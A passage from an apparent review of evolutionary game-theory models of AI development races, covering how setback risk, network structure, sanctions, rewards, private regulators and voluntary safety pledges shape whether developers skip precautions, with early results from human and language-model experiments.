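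This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. If the runner-up received a quarter of the prize when it finished, small leads would be worth less, and the risk above which Always Safe spreads against Always Unsafe would fall from 0.78 to 0.60. The second is that risk rises in proportion to the number of unsafe rounds. Some precautions work only if nobody ever skips them, so a single lapse can be as dangerous as a hundred. If risk worked that way in the model, the original thresholds would apply again.

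Han and colleagues wrote that, for simplicity, they were limiting themselves to three strategies for the time being. The later paper added just one more, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. With that strategy included, Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment.

### Learning from a race that happens once

Developers in the model decide whom to imitate by comparing average payoffs. These averages already include the chance of a disaster, which developers could learn only by watching many races end. If supremacy in AI is a single event, there will be no earlier winners to copy, and the disaster may happen only once.

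The best defence of the model is that it concerns supremacy in one domain, and there can be many domains. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that many companies compete in several markets. They also suggest applying the approach to patent races, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where firms can observe many completed contests. This defence fails for a race towards one system that would dominate every field.

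Some of the results follow from the payoffs and don't depend on the learning process. In the short race with two strategies, a developer that thinks ahead will choose Unsafe at any setback risk below 0.67, because it earns more whatever its rival does. Above that level, the better choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it is making a single decision and considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should be safe above 0.775, the threshold for risk dominance, because risk dominance gives the two kinds of rival equal weight. If it is 80 per cent confident that its rival will be safe, it should be safe above 0.70.

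The share of time spent unsafe over a very long period has no clear meaning for a race that happens only once, and the same is true of the probability that a lone safe developer leads the rest of the industry to become safe. In a single race, developers' choices depend on what they expect others to do, whereas in the model they depend on imitation. A credible assurance given before the race starts could change the outcome at a setback risk of 0.75, but not at 0.5.

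### Who competes with whom

In the basic model, every developer races against every other equally often, but in the network simulations of Cimpeanu and colleagues, developers race against and copy only their neighbours.

The most regular network was a square grid of 1,024 developers with four neighbours each. The others were scale-free networks, in which most developers have few connections and a small number of hubs have very many. Each had 1,000 developers with four connections on average. In one type, new developers were more likely to connect to those that already had many connections. In the other, each new developer connected to both ends of an existing link, which produced many groups of three developers that all competed with one another. The team generated ten networks of each type and ran 25 simulations of 10,000 generations on each network.

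The grid made very little difference, even when each developer had eight neighbours. In the short race, a little safe behaviour appeared near the top of the dilemma zone, where there had been none. The scale-free networks, especially those with many groups of three, reduced unsafe behaviour over much of that zone. The reduction was greatest at setback risks of about 0.65 to 0.78. Unsafe behaviour remained common at lower risks within the zone. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that short races would still need regulation, though less of it.

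The payoffs suggest why hubs can promote safety. Neighbours tend to copy a successful hub, so it ends up surrounded by developers that behave as it does. This reduces an unsafe hub's income. With a setback risk and a detection probability of 0.5 each, as in some of the simulations, an unsafe hub at first earns about 76 from each safe neighbour, but only 38 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub benefits from being copied, because it earns 51 from each neighbour that has become safe.

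Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the short race at a risk of 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs were converted, then levelled off as less connected developers followed. Converting the least connected tenth of the population first produced no such jump. At a risk of 0.1, where unsafe work earns the industry more, unsafe behaviour declined much more gradually. The team therefore argues that regulating a few prominent developers is a fairly safe policy when nobody knows the risk.

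The number of developers that must be committed to safety depends on the length of the race. One safe hub was enough to convert most networks in a long race, but it would not be enough in a short one. Suppose a hub has 60 connections, all to unsafe developers with four connections each. In the short race just described, the hub earns 1.8 from each connection, or 108 in total, while each neighbour earns about 190 in total, so no neighbour has a reason to copy the hub. In the long race, with a setback risk of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.6, the hub earns about 122 in total and each neighbour about 4, so the neighbours copy it almost at once.

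The comparison also shows a weakness in the long-race result. When all payoffs are similar, a hub earns far more than its neighbours simply because it takes part in more races, so they would copy it whatever it did. This may explain why Cimpeanu and colleagues found that hubs in long races tended to be unsafe even where safety was better for the group.

The advantage of these networks depends on developers comparing total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of connections, as if each connection were costly to maintain, part of the long race became even less safe than in a mixed population. Which version is more realistic depends on whether companies imitate the rival with the largest profits or the one with the best return in each market.

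Committed developers had a limited effect even in favourable networks. The team made a random tenth of the hubs permanently safe and gave them either extra speed or so much money that others would always want to copy them, but safety in the short race improved only slightly. In a fully mixed population, making a tenth of all developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest, although Cimpeanu and colleagues expect a larger effect if imitation were less exact. Concentrating on a few developers is therefore justified only if some have far more influence than others and the regulator reaches most of the influential ones.

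### Developers of unequal speed

The developers in these networks differ only in their connections. Those that make the same choice move at the same speed, so two safe developers always tie. Real competitors rarely start out equal, and a difference in speed can make the short race either more or less dangerous.

Suppose that one developer is 20 per cent faster than the other, and that unsafe work still makes each of them 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, the faster one wins the whole prize and earns about 121 per round, while the slower one earns 0.8. The slower developer therefore has almost nothing to lose by cutting corners, which would raise its speed to 1.5 and put it ahead of the leader, at 1.2. At a setback risk of 0.7, it would then expect about 46 per round. The leader can stay in front only by cutting corners too, so both end up unsafe, with expected payoffs of about 55 for the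 leader and 0.5 for the slower developer. Two equally fast developers could have remained safe at this risk, because each would have had half the prize to lose.

If the leader is 60 per cent faster, it can work safely at a speed of 1.6 and still beat an unsafe rival, whose speed is 1.5. It then chooses between winning safely and winning sooner at the risk of a setback, and prefers safety when that risk is above about 0.33. Safety is also best for two equal developers above this threshold, so the leader no longer faces a dilemma. In this version, a lead protects safety only if it exceeds the speed advantage of unsafe work, and a smaller lead is worse for safety than having no lead.

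## Do sanctions, rewards and inspections make a short race safer?

The fastest developer wins a short race, so a measure that doesn't affect speed hardly changes how developers behave. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, Han and colleagues therefore studied sanctions and rewards that change developers' speed. Developers apply these measures to one another and lose some of their own speed in doing so. A developer might sanction a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, or reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge or staff.

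### Slowing an unsafe rival

A sanctioning developer works safely in every round. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it lowers the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. These reductions do not build up over rounds. Two sanctioning developers never sanction each other, so they earn what two Always Safe developers earn.

Suppose the sanction slows both developers by one unit, in a race of 100 rounds with s = 1.5. The unsafe developer covers 1.5 steps in the first round, before the sanction begins, and then moves at 0.5. It needs 197 more rounds to cover the remaining 98.5 steps, so it finishes after 198 rounds instead of 67. It still wins, but its prize is worth about 51 per round instead of 150, before accounting for a setback. The sanctioning developer stops moving and earns about −1 per round instead of the 0.6 it would have earned without sanctioning, a small loss because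 it was going to lose the prize anyway.

When the two reductions are equal and smaller than s, the race lasts

r = (W − s_α) / (s − s_α)

rounds, and the sanctioning strategy risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

Without a sanction, r is W/s and the condition becomes 1 − 1/(3s). A longer delay lowers the threshold. The article states that a smaller r makes the condition easier to meet, but the formula implies the opposite. For s = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.72 with a reduction of 0.5, 0.60 with a reduction of 1 and 0.50 with a reduction of 1.25. With a reduction of 1.5, neither developer makes any progress and the threshold falls to 0.33, the point where safety becomes best for the group. An equal sanction can therefore eliminate the whole dilemma zone, but it cannot make safety spread below that zone.

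A sanction works differently when it slows the rival much more than the developer imposing it, because it can then change who wins. If the safe developer gives up 0.2 of its speed to slow the rival by 1, it moves at 0.8 and the rival at 0.5, so the safe developer wins the prize after about 125 rounds. The next table compares the two sanctions at a setback risk of 0.6, inside the dilemma zone. Two safe developers earn 51 each in every column, and two unsafe ones earn 30.8.

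| | No sanction | Costs 1, slows rival by 1 | Costs 0.2, slows rival by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe developer against unsafe | 0.6 | −1.0 | 81.6 |
| Unsafe developer against safe | 61.0 | 21.8 | 1.5 |
| Safety spreads above a risk of | 0.78 | 0.62 | any risk |

The costly sanction narrowly fails at this risk. Its exact threshold is 0.62, above the 0.60 given by the formula, because the unsafe developer has the whole market while its rival makes no progress.

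The costly sanction's effect also depends on averaging payoffs per round. The sanction delays the winner's prize without reducing it, so it would not deter a developer that cared about total earnings. For such a developer, it would raise the threshold for safety from 0.66 to 0.69, because a longer race gives the unsafe developer more market income. The cheap sanction would still work because it takes the prize away.

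### Speeding up a safe one

A rewarding developer also works safely in every round, but it responds to a safe round by raising the other developer's speed by s_β, at a cost of s_α to its own. When two rewarding developers meet, each moves at 1 + s_β − s_α. Against an unsafe rival, a rewarding developer does no better than an Always Safe one. Its strategy risk-dominates Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

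A reward therefore helps only if it adds more speed to the team receiving it than it takes from the team giving it, whereas a sanction can help even when it slows both teams equally. With s_α = 0.2 and s_β = 1, the threshold for s = 1.5 falls from 0.78 to 0.60.

Rewarding developers have a more serious weakness, because an Always Safe developer accepts the extra speed without rewarding them in return. It therefore wins the whole prize and earns 201 per round, while the rewarding developer earns 1. Rewards disappear soon after they have made an industry safe, and unsafe developers can then return. Han and colleagues find that rewarding developers are always rare but act as a catalyst, because they can replace unsafe developers and then be replaced by safe ones.

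### How often developers remain unsafe

Risk dominance compares only two strategies, so it can't show the combined effect of these replacements. The next table gives the share of time that all developers are unsafe when Always Safe and one of the two incentive strategies are also available. The shares follow from Han and colleagues' payoffs and the fixation formula, with 100 developers, s = 1.5 and a selection strength of 0.01, the value they use for these results.

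| Measure | Setback risk 0.2 | Setback risk 0.6 | Setback risk 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% |
| Sanction: costs 1, slows rival by 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 49% |
| Sanction: costs 0.2, slows rival by 1 | 5% | 2% | under 1% |
| Sanction: costs 1.5, slows rival by 3 | almost 100% | 99% | 31% |
| Reward: costs 1, adds 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 92% |
| Reward: costs 0.2, adds 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 41% |
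| Reward: costs 1.5, adds 3 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 20% |

At a risk of 0.75, developers are still unsafe about half of the time under the first sanction, even though the sanctioning strategy comfortably risk-dominates Always Unsafe. This happens because Always Safe developers benefit from the sanctions without imposing them. The population can drift to Always Safe, as it can from Conditionally Safe in a long race, and an unsafe developer can then take over again.

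Sanctions usually reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards of the same size. The exception in the table is the largest pair, where the sanction stops both developers and the reward makes two cooperating developers much faster. Han and colleagues report the same ordering for these values. When they allowed both incentive strategies at once, the result was close to that with sanctions alone, because a sanctioning developer also accepts a reward without returning it.

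### When the same sanction does harm

The highly efficient sanction nearly eliminates unsafe work both at a risk of 0.6, where developers are better off working safely, and at 0.2, where they are better off working unsafely. It raises their average income from 30.8 to about 50.6 per round at 0.6, but lowers it from 61.6 to about 51.5 at 0.2. Han and colleagues call the effect at 0.2 over-regulation. They find it only when sanctions are so efficient that the safe developer overtakes its rival and wins at almost any level of risk.

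A regulator who does not know the risk must weigh a gain of about 20 in the dilemma zone against a loss of about 10 outside it. If these were the only two possibilities, encouraging such a sanction would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being in the dilemma zone exceeded about one in three. But this threshold depends on how much faster unsafe work is. If it were five times as fast, an all-unsafe industry would earn about 202 per round at a risk of 0.2, and a sanction strong enough to make it safe would cut developers' income by three quarters. In the dilemma zone, developers can gain at most about 34 per round from the sanction, whatever the speed advantage. Large harm to outsiders would favour the sanction in either zone.

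Rewards did not cause over-regulation in any of the cases Han and colleagues studied. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be better when a high risk is clear early on, as with new aircraft or medical products. Judging by the table, rewards may have avoided over-regulation because they often had no effect. They left behaviour unchanged at a risk of 0.2, but also at 0.6, where safe behaviour would have been better.

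Rewards can make safe work better than unsafe work in the innovation zone, but the comparison also assumes that unsafe work remains best there. Two developers who exchange the reward that takes little from the giver move at a speed of 1.8 and earn 91 each per round, while two unsafe developers earn at most 77, even without a setback. The best outcome would then be an industry whose members help one another to work safely and fast. Imitation doesn't produce this outcome, because each developer earns more by accepting help and giving none. An outside body that paid for the extra speed might avoid this problem, but the model includes only rewards between competitors.

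Han and colleagues analyse only short races here, and find that their results hold when customers sometimes detect unsafe work. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) shows the same trade-off for sanctions that apply to everyone, and contrasts them with sanctions that apply only to developers who have signed a pledge.

### Inspectors who have to earn a living

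In the basic race model, detection is free and happens with a fixed probability. Real inspection needs skilled people, and their employers may prefer to save the money. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds inspectors with their own incentives to the model. It studies a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them.

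Each private regulator chooses whether to be thorough or lax. A thorough one pays an extra cost of 1 and detects an unsafe company with a probability of 0.6 in the main example, while a lax one detects nothing. Companies see this choice before they act, and can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when their regulator is thorough. Detection matters more here than in the original race because the regulator can slow an unsafe company to half the speed of a safe one, so the company may lose the prize as well as one round's income.

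Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty pays them only when they catch an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays them by default, but the government takes the money back if it learns they missed an unsafe company. The table gives a regulator's payoff under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
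|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the bounty, lax regulators earn more than thorough ones in every row, so regulators stop investing and companies in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. This is partly because the bounty is too small. A bounty of 1.2 collected 60 per cent of the time brings in 0.72, which is less than the cost of 1 for being thorough. A bounty above about 1.67 would make thoroughness worthwhile as long as companies were always unsafe. It would still fail once companies learned to behave well under a thorough regulator, because the regulator would then have no unsafe companies to catch.

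The vigilant incentive solves that problem because a regulator whose presence keeps companies safe still gets paid. In the last row, a thorough regulator earns more than a lax one whenever the payment exceeds the extra cost of thoroughness. But in the first row, where companies become safe regardless of who inspects them, a lax regulator earns 1.20 and a thorough one 0.20. Thorough inspection then becomes less common, and unsafe behaviour can return. Accordingly, Bova and colleagues find that many but not all regulators in the dilemma zone are thorough.

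Bova and colleagues also compare this market of private regulators with a government inspector who is always thorough and just as good at detection. This inspector removes the dilemma zone but causes much more over-regulation outside it. Private regulators give up where they cannot deter companies, and Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits over-regulation when the government doesn't know the risk. The advantage shrinks if AI accidents hurt the public. In their calculations, over-regulation stops mattering much once harm to the public reaches about a fifth of society's benefit from having the technology sooner.

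In their own illustration, the result depends on beliefs about the risk and about how much speed is gained by skipping precautions. They suppose that the risk from large language models is around 50 per cent and that skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. At that speed, the innovation zone extends up to a risk of 75 per cent, so most cases fall within it and the market mainly causes over-regulation. If skipping precautions made development only 1.5 times as fast, the same risk would lie in the dilemma zone.

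The scheme also requires the government to monitor AI companies itself, because it can withdraw a payment only if it discovers what the private regulator missed. Race length enters the model only through the prize per round. Bova and colleagues fix this prize at 100, so their findings apply to short races. They did not examine whether regulators would behave differently in a long one.

### Regulators, users and the press

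Three later models leave out the race and look more closely at the people around the developers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding when users adopt the system. If users cannot tell good regulators from bad ones, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it saves money by not enforcing them. In the long run, regulators then never enforce the rules, however severe the penalty for unsafe developers.

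Rewarding regulators for catching offenders leads to cycles, for much the same reason that the bounty fails. Once enforcement has made developers safe, regulators have no one to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. The result is better when users adopt only if the regulator has a good reputation, because enforcement then secures the regulator's funding even when every developer complies. In the main example the funding is worth 4, so enforcement is worthwhile for the regulator if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5. When enforcement is too expensive, cautious users can miss out on a product that would have been useful to them even if it were unsafe.

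Users still need some way to learn who is doing a good job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators, who can investigate at a cost or make a recommendation without checking. If all users follow recommendations, investigation pays when

p_w × (b_I + c_w) > c_I,

where p_w is the chance that an unchecked recommendation is wrong, b_I the reputation gained from a correct one, c_w the reputation lost from a wrong one, and c_I the cost of investigating. With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, an investigation costing 0.5 pays if a correct recommendation brings any benefit at all. One costing 5 pays only if that benefit exceeds 9.

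The effect depends on whom commentators investigate. When they report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products, developers become safe, and regulators have little reason to enforce rules. When they report on regulators instead, developers still need a regulator to keep them safe. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in a single round. The simulated developers were mostly safe when commentators investigated them and less so when commentators investigated regulators.

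In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users check developers themselves. The model treats trust as checking less often, so a trusting user saves money but may miss a change in the developer's behaviour. Some users check every time and stop using a product once they find it unsafe, while others check only occasionally after several good experiences. The model has three lasting outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that nearly everyone adopts, and safe AI that nearly everyone adopts. For safe AI to be widely adopted, the penalty must be larger than the extra cost of safety, and checking must be cheap enough that users keep doing it at least some of the time.

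The number of rounds in Bashir and colleagues' model measures how long one user deals with one developer. An unsafe developer earns from a vigilant user only once, so a longer relationship makes safety more attractive. The models by Alalawi and colleagues and by Balabanova and colleagues have no rounds. None of the three models includes a prize for finishing first, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not fully capture race dynamics.

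### How a prize changes the penalty

A penalty has to outweigh the cost of precautions and, if there is a prize, the advantage of winning it. When the setback risk is 0.6, the payoffs that decide risk dominance in the short race add up to 51.6 for Always Safe and 91.8 for Always Unsafe, before any fine. If every unsafe developer is fined in every round, it pays the fine against both kinds of rival, so safety spreads only if the fine exceeds half the difference, which is about 20 per round, or 20 times the cost of precautions. In a race of a million rounds with the same prize, the sums are 1.605 and 1.769, and a fine of just over 0.08 per round is enough.

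Public exposure has the same limitation if its only effect is to drive away customers. Even if the press exposed every unsafe round in the short race, the risk above which safety spreads would fall only from 0.78 to 0.76. Exposure would be far more effective if users could also refuse the finished product, because supremacy would then be worth little to a developer they did not trust.

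## Can voluntary commitments do better than general sanctions?

A general sanction punishes every unsafe developer, even in races where skipping precautions benefits the industry as a whole. In their paper on voluntary commitments, Han and colleagues propose punishing only developers that promised to be safe and broke the promise. Each developer decides before the race whether to sign a pledge, and those that refuse can skip precautions without penalty. Under this scheme, a regulator would not need to know the setback risk in advance.

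The proposal starts from soft law, meaning codes of conduct, professional guidelines and private standards that firms adopt voluntarily and governments can't directly enforce. Han and colleagues also let firms choose whether to commit, but they make the commitment binding on those that do.

### Five ways to treat a pledge

The pledge covers a race between two developers and takes effect only if both sign. The names on the left are plain-language versions of the paper's labels.

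| Strategy | Label in the paper | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | AS-in | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Punishing signatory | PS | Yes | Safe, and punishes an unsafe rival | Unsafe |
| Cheat | AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | AU-out | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | AS-out | No | – | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the open risk-taker's behaviour "honest" and the cheat's "dishonest". Either the rival or an outside institution can punish the cheat. Both slow the cheat down, as the earlier sanctions do, but only the rival loses some of its own speed by punishing.

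One form of punishment slows the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, while another slows both by 1. In a race that takes 100 rounds at speed 1, with a prize of 10,000, a safe player moves at 1 and a cheat at s = 1.5 before any punishment. The first punishment reduces the punisher's speed to 0.7 and the cheat's to 0.5. The punisher then wins after about 143 rounds and earns 71.5 per round, while the cheat earns 1.7. Under the second punishment, the punisher stops moving and the cheat wins.

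Committing also reduces each signatory's payoff by ε per round, because signatories give up other options. Han and colleagues don't report a value for ε. The calculations below assume that ε is 1, the same as the reduction from taking precautions, and that it applies only when both developers have signed.

### Why open risk-takers need no punishment

A signatory that meets an open risk-taker knows before the first round that there is no pledge, so it cuts corners too. At a setback risk of 0.6, each earns 30.8 per round. Against the same rival, an Always Safe developer would earn 0.6, and a Conditionally Safe developer, which reacts a round too late, would earn 2.0.

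Meetings between signatories and open risk-takers favour neither, as with the reciprocators that carried their own risk in a long race. If Π(S,S) is what two safe developers each earn, prize included, and Π(U,U) what two unsafe ones earn, signatories therefore risk-dominate open risk-takers when

Π(S,S) − ε > Π(U,U).

Apart from the cost of signing, this is the same as the condition for safety to be best for developers. In the short race, it holds only when the risk of a setback is above 0.34 if signing is free, or above 0.35 if signing costs 1. Always Safe developers spread only when the risk is above 0.78.

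The pledge also makes an unsafe industry much easier to convert. A lone signatory among open risk-takers earns as much as they do, so it loses nothing while it waits for a second signatory. At a setback risk of 0.9 and a selection strength of 1, it has about a one in three chance of converting the industry, compared with about one in 10²⁸ for a lone Always Safe developer.

### Results in the three zones

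The next table gives the share of time developers are unsafe, for one setback risk from each zone. The shares follow from the payoffs and the fixation formula, with 100 developers and the paper's selection strength of 1. "No pledge" means developers can punish any unsafe rival.

| Setback risk | Cheap punishment, no pledge | Cheap punishment, with pledge | Costly punishment, no pledge | Costly punishment, with pledge |
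|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (innovation zone) | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 (dilemma zone) | 1% | 2% | almost 100% | 6% |
| 0.9 (compliance zone) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

In the innovation zone, punishment that does little harm to the punisher causes the over-regulation described earlier if there is no pledge. With a pledge, developers avoid this by not signing. In the dilemma zone, the pledge makes little difference if punishing does the punisher little harm, but it makes punishment work when that harm is large and punishment would otherwise fail. The published results have the same pattern, and Han and colleagues report that it also holds at selection strengths of 0.1 and 10.

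They also report that safe outsiders predominate at high risk, and that at a risk of 0.75 developers are safe with or without a pledge. The payoffs don't fully support either finding. Signatories cut corners against safe outsiders and take the prize, so they should risk-dominate those outsiders. At a risk of 0.75, with costly punishment and no pledge, the formula gives an industry that is nearly always unsafe in the very long run. But the probabilities behind that result are below one in 10¹⁰⁰, so rounding errors could easily change the computed shares, and no real industry would last long enough for such small probabilities to matter.

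### Cheats and the cost of signing

The gap between 2 and 6 per cent in the dilemma zone comes from cheats. Ordinary signatories can replace punishing ones by drift, just as Always Safe developers can replace sanctioning ones, and cheats can then take over. A punishing signatory can drive the cheats out again only if punishing them does little harm to itself.

Under costly punishment, a modest fee for signing makes the pledge work better. Cheats, who sign the pledge but don't keep it, disappear only by turning into open risk-takers. The fee gives them a reason to switch, because two cheats both pay it while two open risk-takers pay nothing. Signatories who keep the pledge can then replace the open risk-takers. If signing were free, cheats would have no reason to stop signing, and developers would be unsafe about 67 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.6, compared with 6 per cent when signing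 costs 1.

The pledge's effect depends heavily on when developers pay this fee. If a willing developer had to pay even when its rival refused, the first signatories in an unsafe industry would earn less than everyone else, and developers would be unsafe about half of the time. Han, Santos and colleagues claim in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of the work, that pledges bring high levels of the most beneficial behaviour across the range of risks and speeds. When punishment is weak, whether this claim holds depends on how the pledge charges its members.

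For a commitment to be viable, signing can't cost developers more than they gain from both being safe. In the short race, this limit is about 20 per round (20 times the cost of precautions) when the risk of a setback is 0.6, and about 5 when the risk is 0.4. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, found the same limit in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing, so a pledge backed by punishment is viable as long as joining costs each player less than 1.

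In that game, spending more on punishment did not raise the limit, because players who never joined could not be punished. Rewarding players for keeping the pledge did raise it, from 1 to 3 with a reward of 2 per player. Spending part of the budget on rewards just for joining also increased cooperation, especially when the rest went on punishment. These comparisons assume that rewards and punishments are equally cost-effective, and Han points out that rewards may become more expensive once most players comply.

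When developers are unequal, the leader may need to pay the slower one to sign. In the earlier example, one developer is 20 per cent faster and the setback risk is 0.7. If both sign, the leader earns about 121 per round and the slower developer 0.8. If neither signs, they earn about 55 and 0.5. A signing cost of 1 would exceed the slower developer's gain, so it would refuse, although the leader gains enough to cover that cost many times over. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) includes such a transfer in a model of firms choosing between technologies, where the firm with the more profitable technology compensates the other. The pledge model for the AI race has no such payments.

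### Punishment by a rival or by an institution

A developer that punishes broken pledges has a conflict of interest. When punishing sets it back only slightly, it does better if its rival breaks the pledge, earning 71.5 per round against a cheat and 51 against an honest signatory. If it could falsely accuse an honest rival in every round, it would earn more than 70. Han and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper on sanctions that developers might slow competitors for nefarious reasons, for example through cyberattacks, but they model only punishment of actual unsafe behaviour. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024), a study of cooperation in groups, argues that a prior commitment reduces abusive punishment because it settles what everyone is expected to do. A commitment helps only if others can check whether an accusation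 is true.

An institution outside the race isn't competing for the prize, and it prevents signatories from leaving punishment to each other. Han and colleagues tested institutions that reduce a cheat's speed by 1 or by 0.5. With a reduction of 1, the honest signatory wins and earns about 102 per round while the cheat earns 1.3, so cheating fails whatever the risk of a setback. Without pledges, the same institution would also suppress unsafe work in the innovation zone.

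A speed reduction of 0.5 gives weaker results in the dilemma zone, as expected from the payoffs. It slows the cheat to the speed of a safe developer, but if punishment starts after the first round, the cheat has already gained half a step, keeps that lead and wins the prize. A developer then gains by cheating on an honest signatory at any setback risk below about 0.5.

Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could enforce safety pledges. They contrast this with the Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for developers to promise to share extreme profits with society, which they say needs substantial legal infrastructure. Yet they also expect the enforcing institution to be international, because the competitors may be. A court would be more likely to award damages than to slow a company down. To make cheating on a signatory unprofitable in the short race, damages would have to exceed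 about 10 per round at a setback risk of 0.6, and 40 at a risk of 0.4.

### Catching a breach before the race ends

The results assume that the punisher sees every breach and responds in the next round. Suppose instead that it sees each breach with probability d, and that each one it sees costs the cheat s_β of its speed and the punisher s_α. On average, the punisher is then faster than the cheat only if

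d > (s − 1) / (s_β − s_α).

Punishers who use the punishment that sets them back less therefore have to catch more than 71 per cent of breaches, and an institution that slows cheats by 1 has to catch more than half. With the punishment that sets them back more, punishers can't get ahead even if they catch every breach.

Discovering the cheating late can be just as damaging. An unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish. The honest developer can still win if a punisher discovers the cheating after 36 rounds, but no later, and punishes every subsequent breach with the punishment that slows the punisher only slightly. An institution that slows the cheat by 1 without slowing the honest developer can start as late as about round 50. Penalties that arrive after a long investigation would have to take away the prize.

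The five strategies also leave out a signatory that breaks the pledge only once. If the punishment stops only the cheat, the punisher gains 0.7 of a step in the next round, more than enough to overcome the cheat's half-step lead. If it stops both for one round, the cheat keeps that lead when they resume normal speed and wins the whole prize, worth about 100 per round, with a setback risk of less than 1 per cent. Honest signatories earn 51, so a single breach would be well worth it.

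### Refusals in larger groups and harm to outsiders

Han and colleagues study only pledges between two developers, though they expect the main conclusions to hold for more. A pledge that needed everyone's signature would be fragile in a large group, because a single refusal would leave the signatories free to cut corners too. If 10 per cent of developers refuse to sign, all ten members of a randomly chosen group would sign only about 35 per cent of the time.

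Letting developers refuse the pledge is an advantage only if their unsafe work harms nobody else. In the earlier example, where a disaster harms outsiders by 100 for every round worked, safety is best for developers and outsiders combined at any setback risk above 0.15. At a risk of 0.2, developers would still refuse the pledge because they earn more without it, so the general sanction that looked like over-regulation would give the better result.

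### What the pledge would do in a long race

Han and colleagues limit their claim that voluntary commitments work to short races. Part of their argument also applies to long races, because signatories and open risk-takers still behave alike when they meet. If there were no detection and signing were free, signatories would risk-dominate open risk-takers in a million-round race at any setback risk above 0.50, the point where safety becomes best for developers. Always Safe developers would need a risk of 0.64 to risk-dominate open risk-takers.

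But the signing cost would have to be far lower. At a setback risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn only 0.2 more per round than two unsafe ones, so a signing cost of 1, which developers can easily bear in the short race, would rule out the pledge. Letting developers refuse to sign also wouldn't prevent the excessive safety that can arise in a long race when detection is likely, because they can win customers from rivals caught being unsafe without signing anything themselves.

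Punishment through speed could even encourage cheating. At a setback risk of 0.6, a cheat earns 0.97 per round if an honest signatory doesn't punish it, slightly less than the 1.0 it would earn by keeping its promise. The costly punishment stops the punisher completely and leaves the cheat with the whole market of 4 per round, or 1.6 after accounting for the risk of a setback, which is more than it would earn by keeping its promise.

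The cheap punishment has a similar effect if only the winner risks a setback, as the model assumes. A punished cheat loses the race, so it no longer risks a disaster, and it still earns about 1.7 per round from the market. If it bore the risk of its own unsafe work, it would earn about 0.7, and the punishment would deter it. In a long race, a fine or a loss of customers would be a more reliable penalty, because it reduces the market income developers depend on.

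## Do people and language models behave as the model predicts?

The results described so far come from calculations and simulations in which developers follow fixed rules. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published a study in which people made the choices in the race, and in August Pham and colleagues published one with language models. People responded much less to the risk of a setback than the theory predicts, and the language models differed too much from one another for a single description to fit them all. Neither study varied the length of the race, so evidence on time horizons has to come from other experiments.

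### One race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people on the online platform Prolific, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played one race as a company against another participant. The payoffs in each round were the usual ones without detection, counted in points. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes the average race nine rounds long. Whoever had made more progress by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

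Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. During the race, players could see both companies' previous choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to act more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they acted unsafely.

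| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The two groups in the registered comparison behaved almost identically. In the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, participants chose Unsafe more than half of the time, even though two players can expect 59 points each if both always choose Safe and 6.8 each if both always choose Unsafe.

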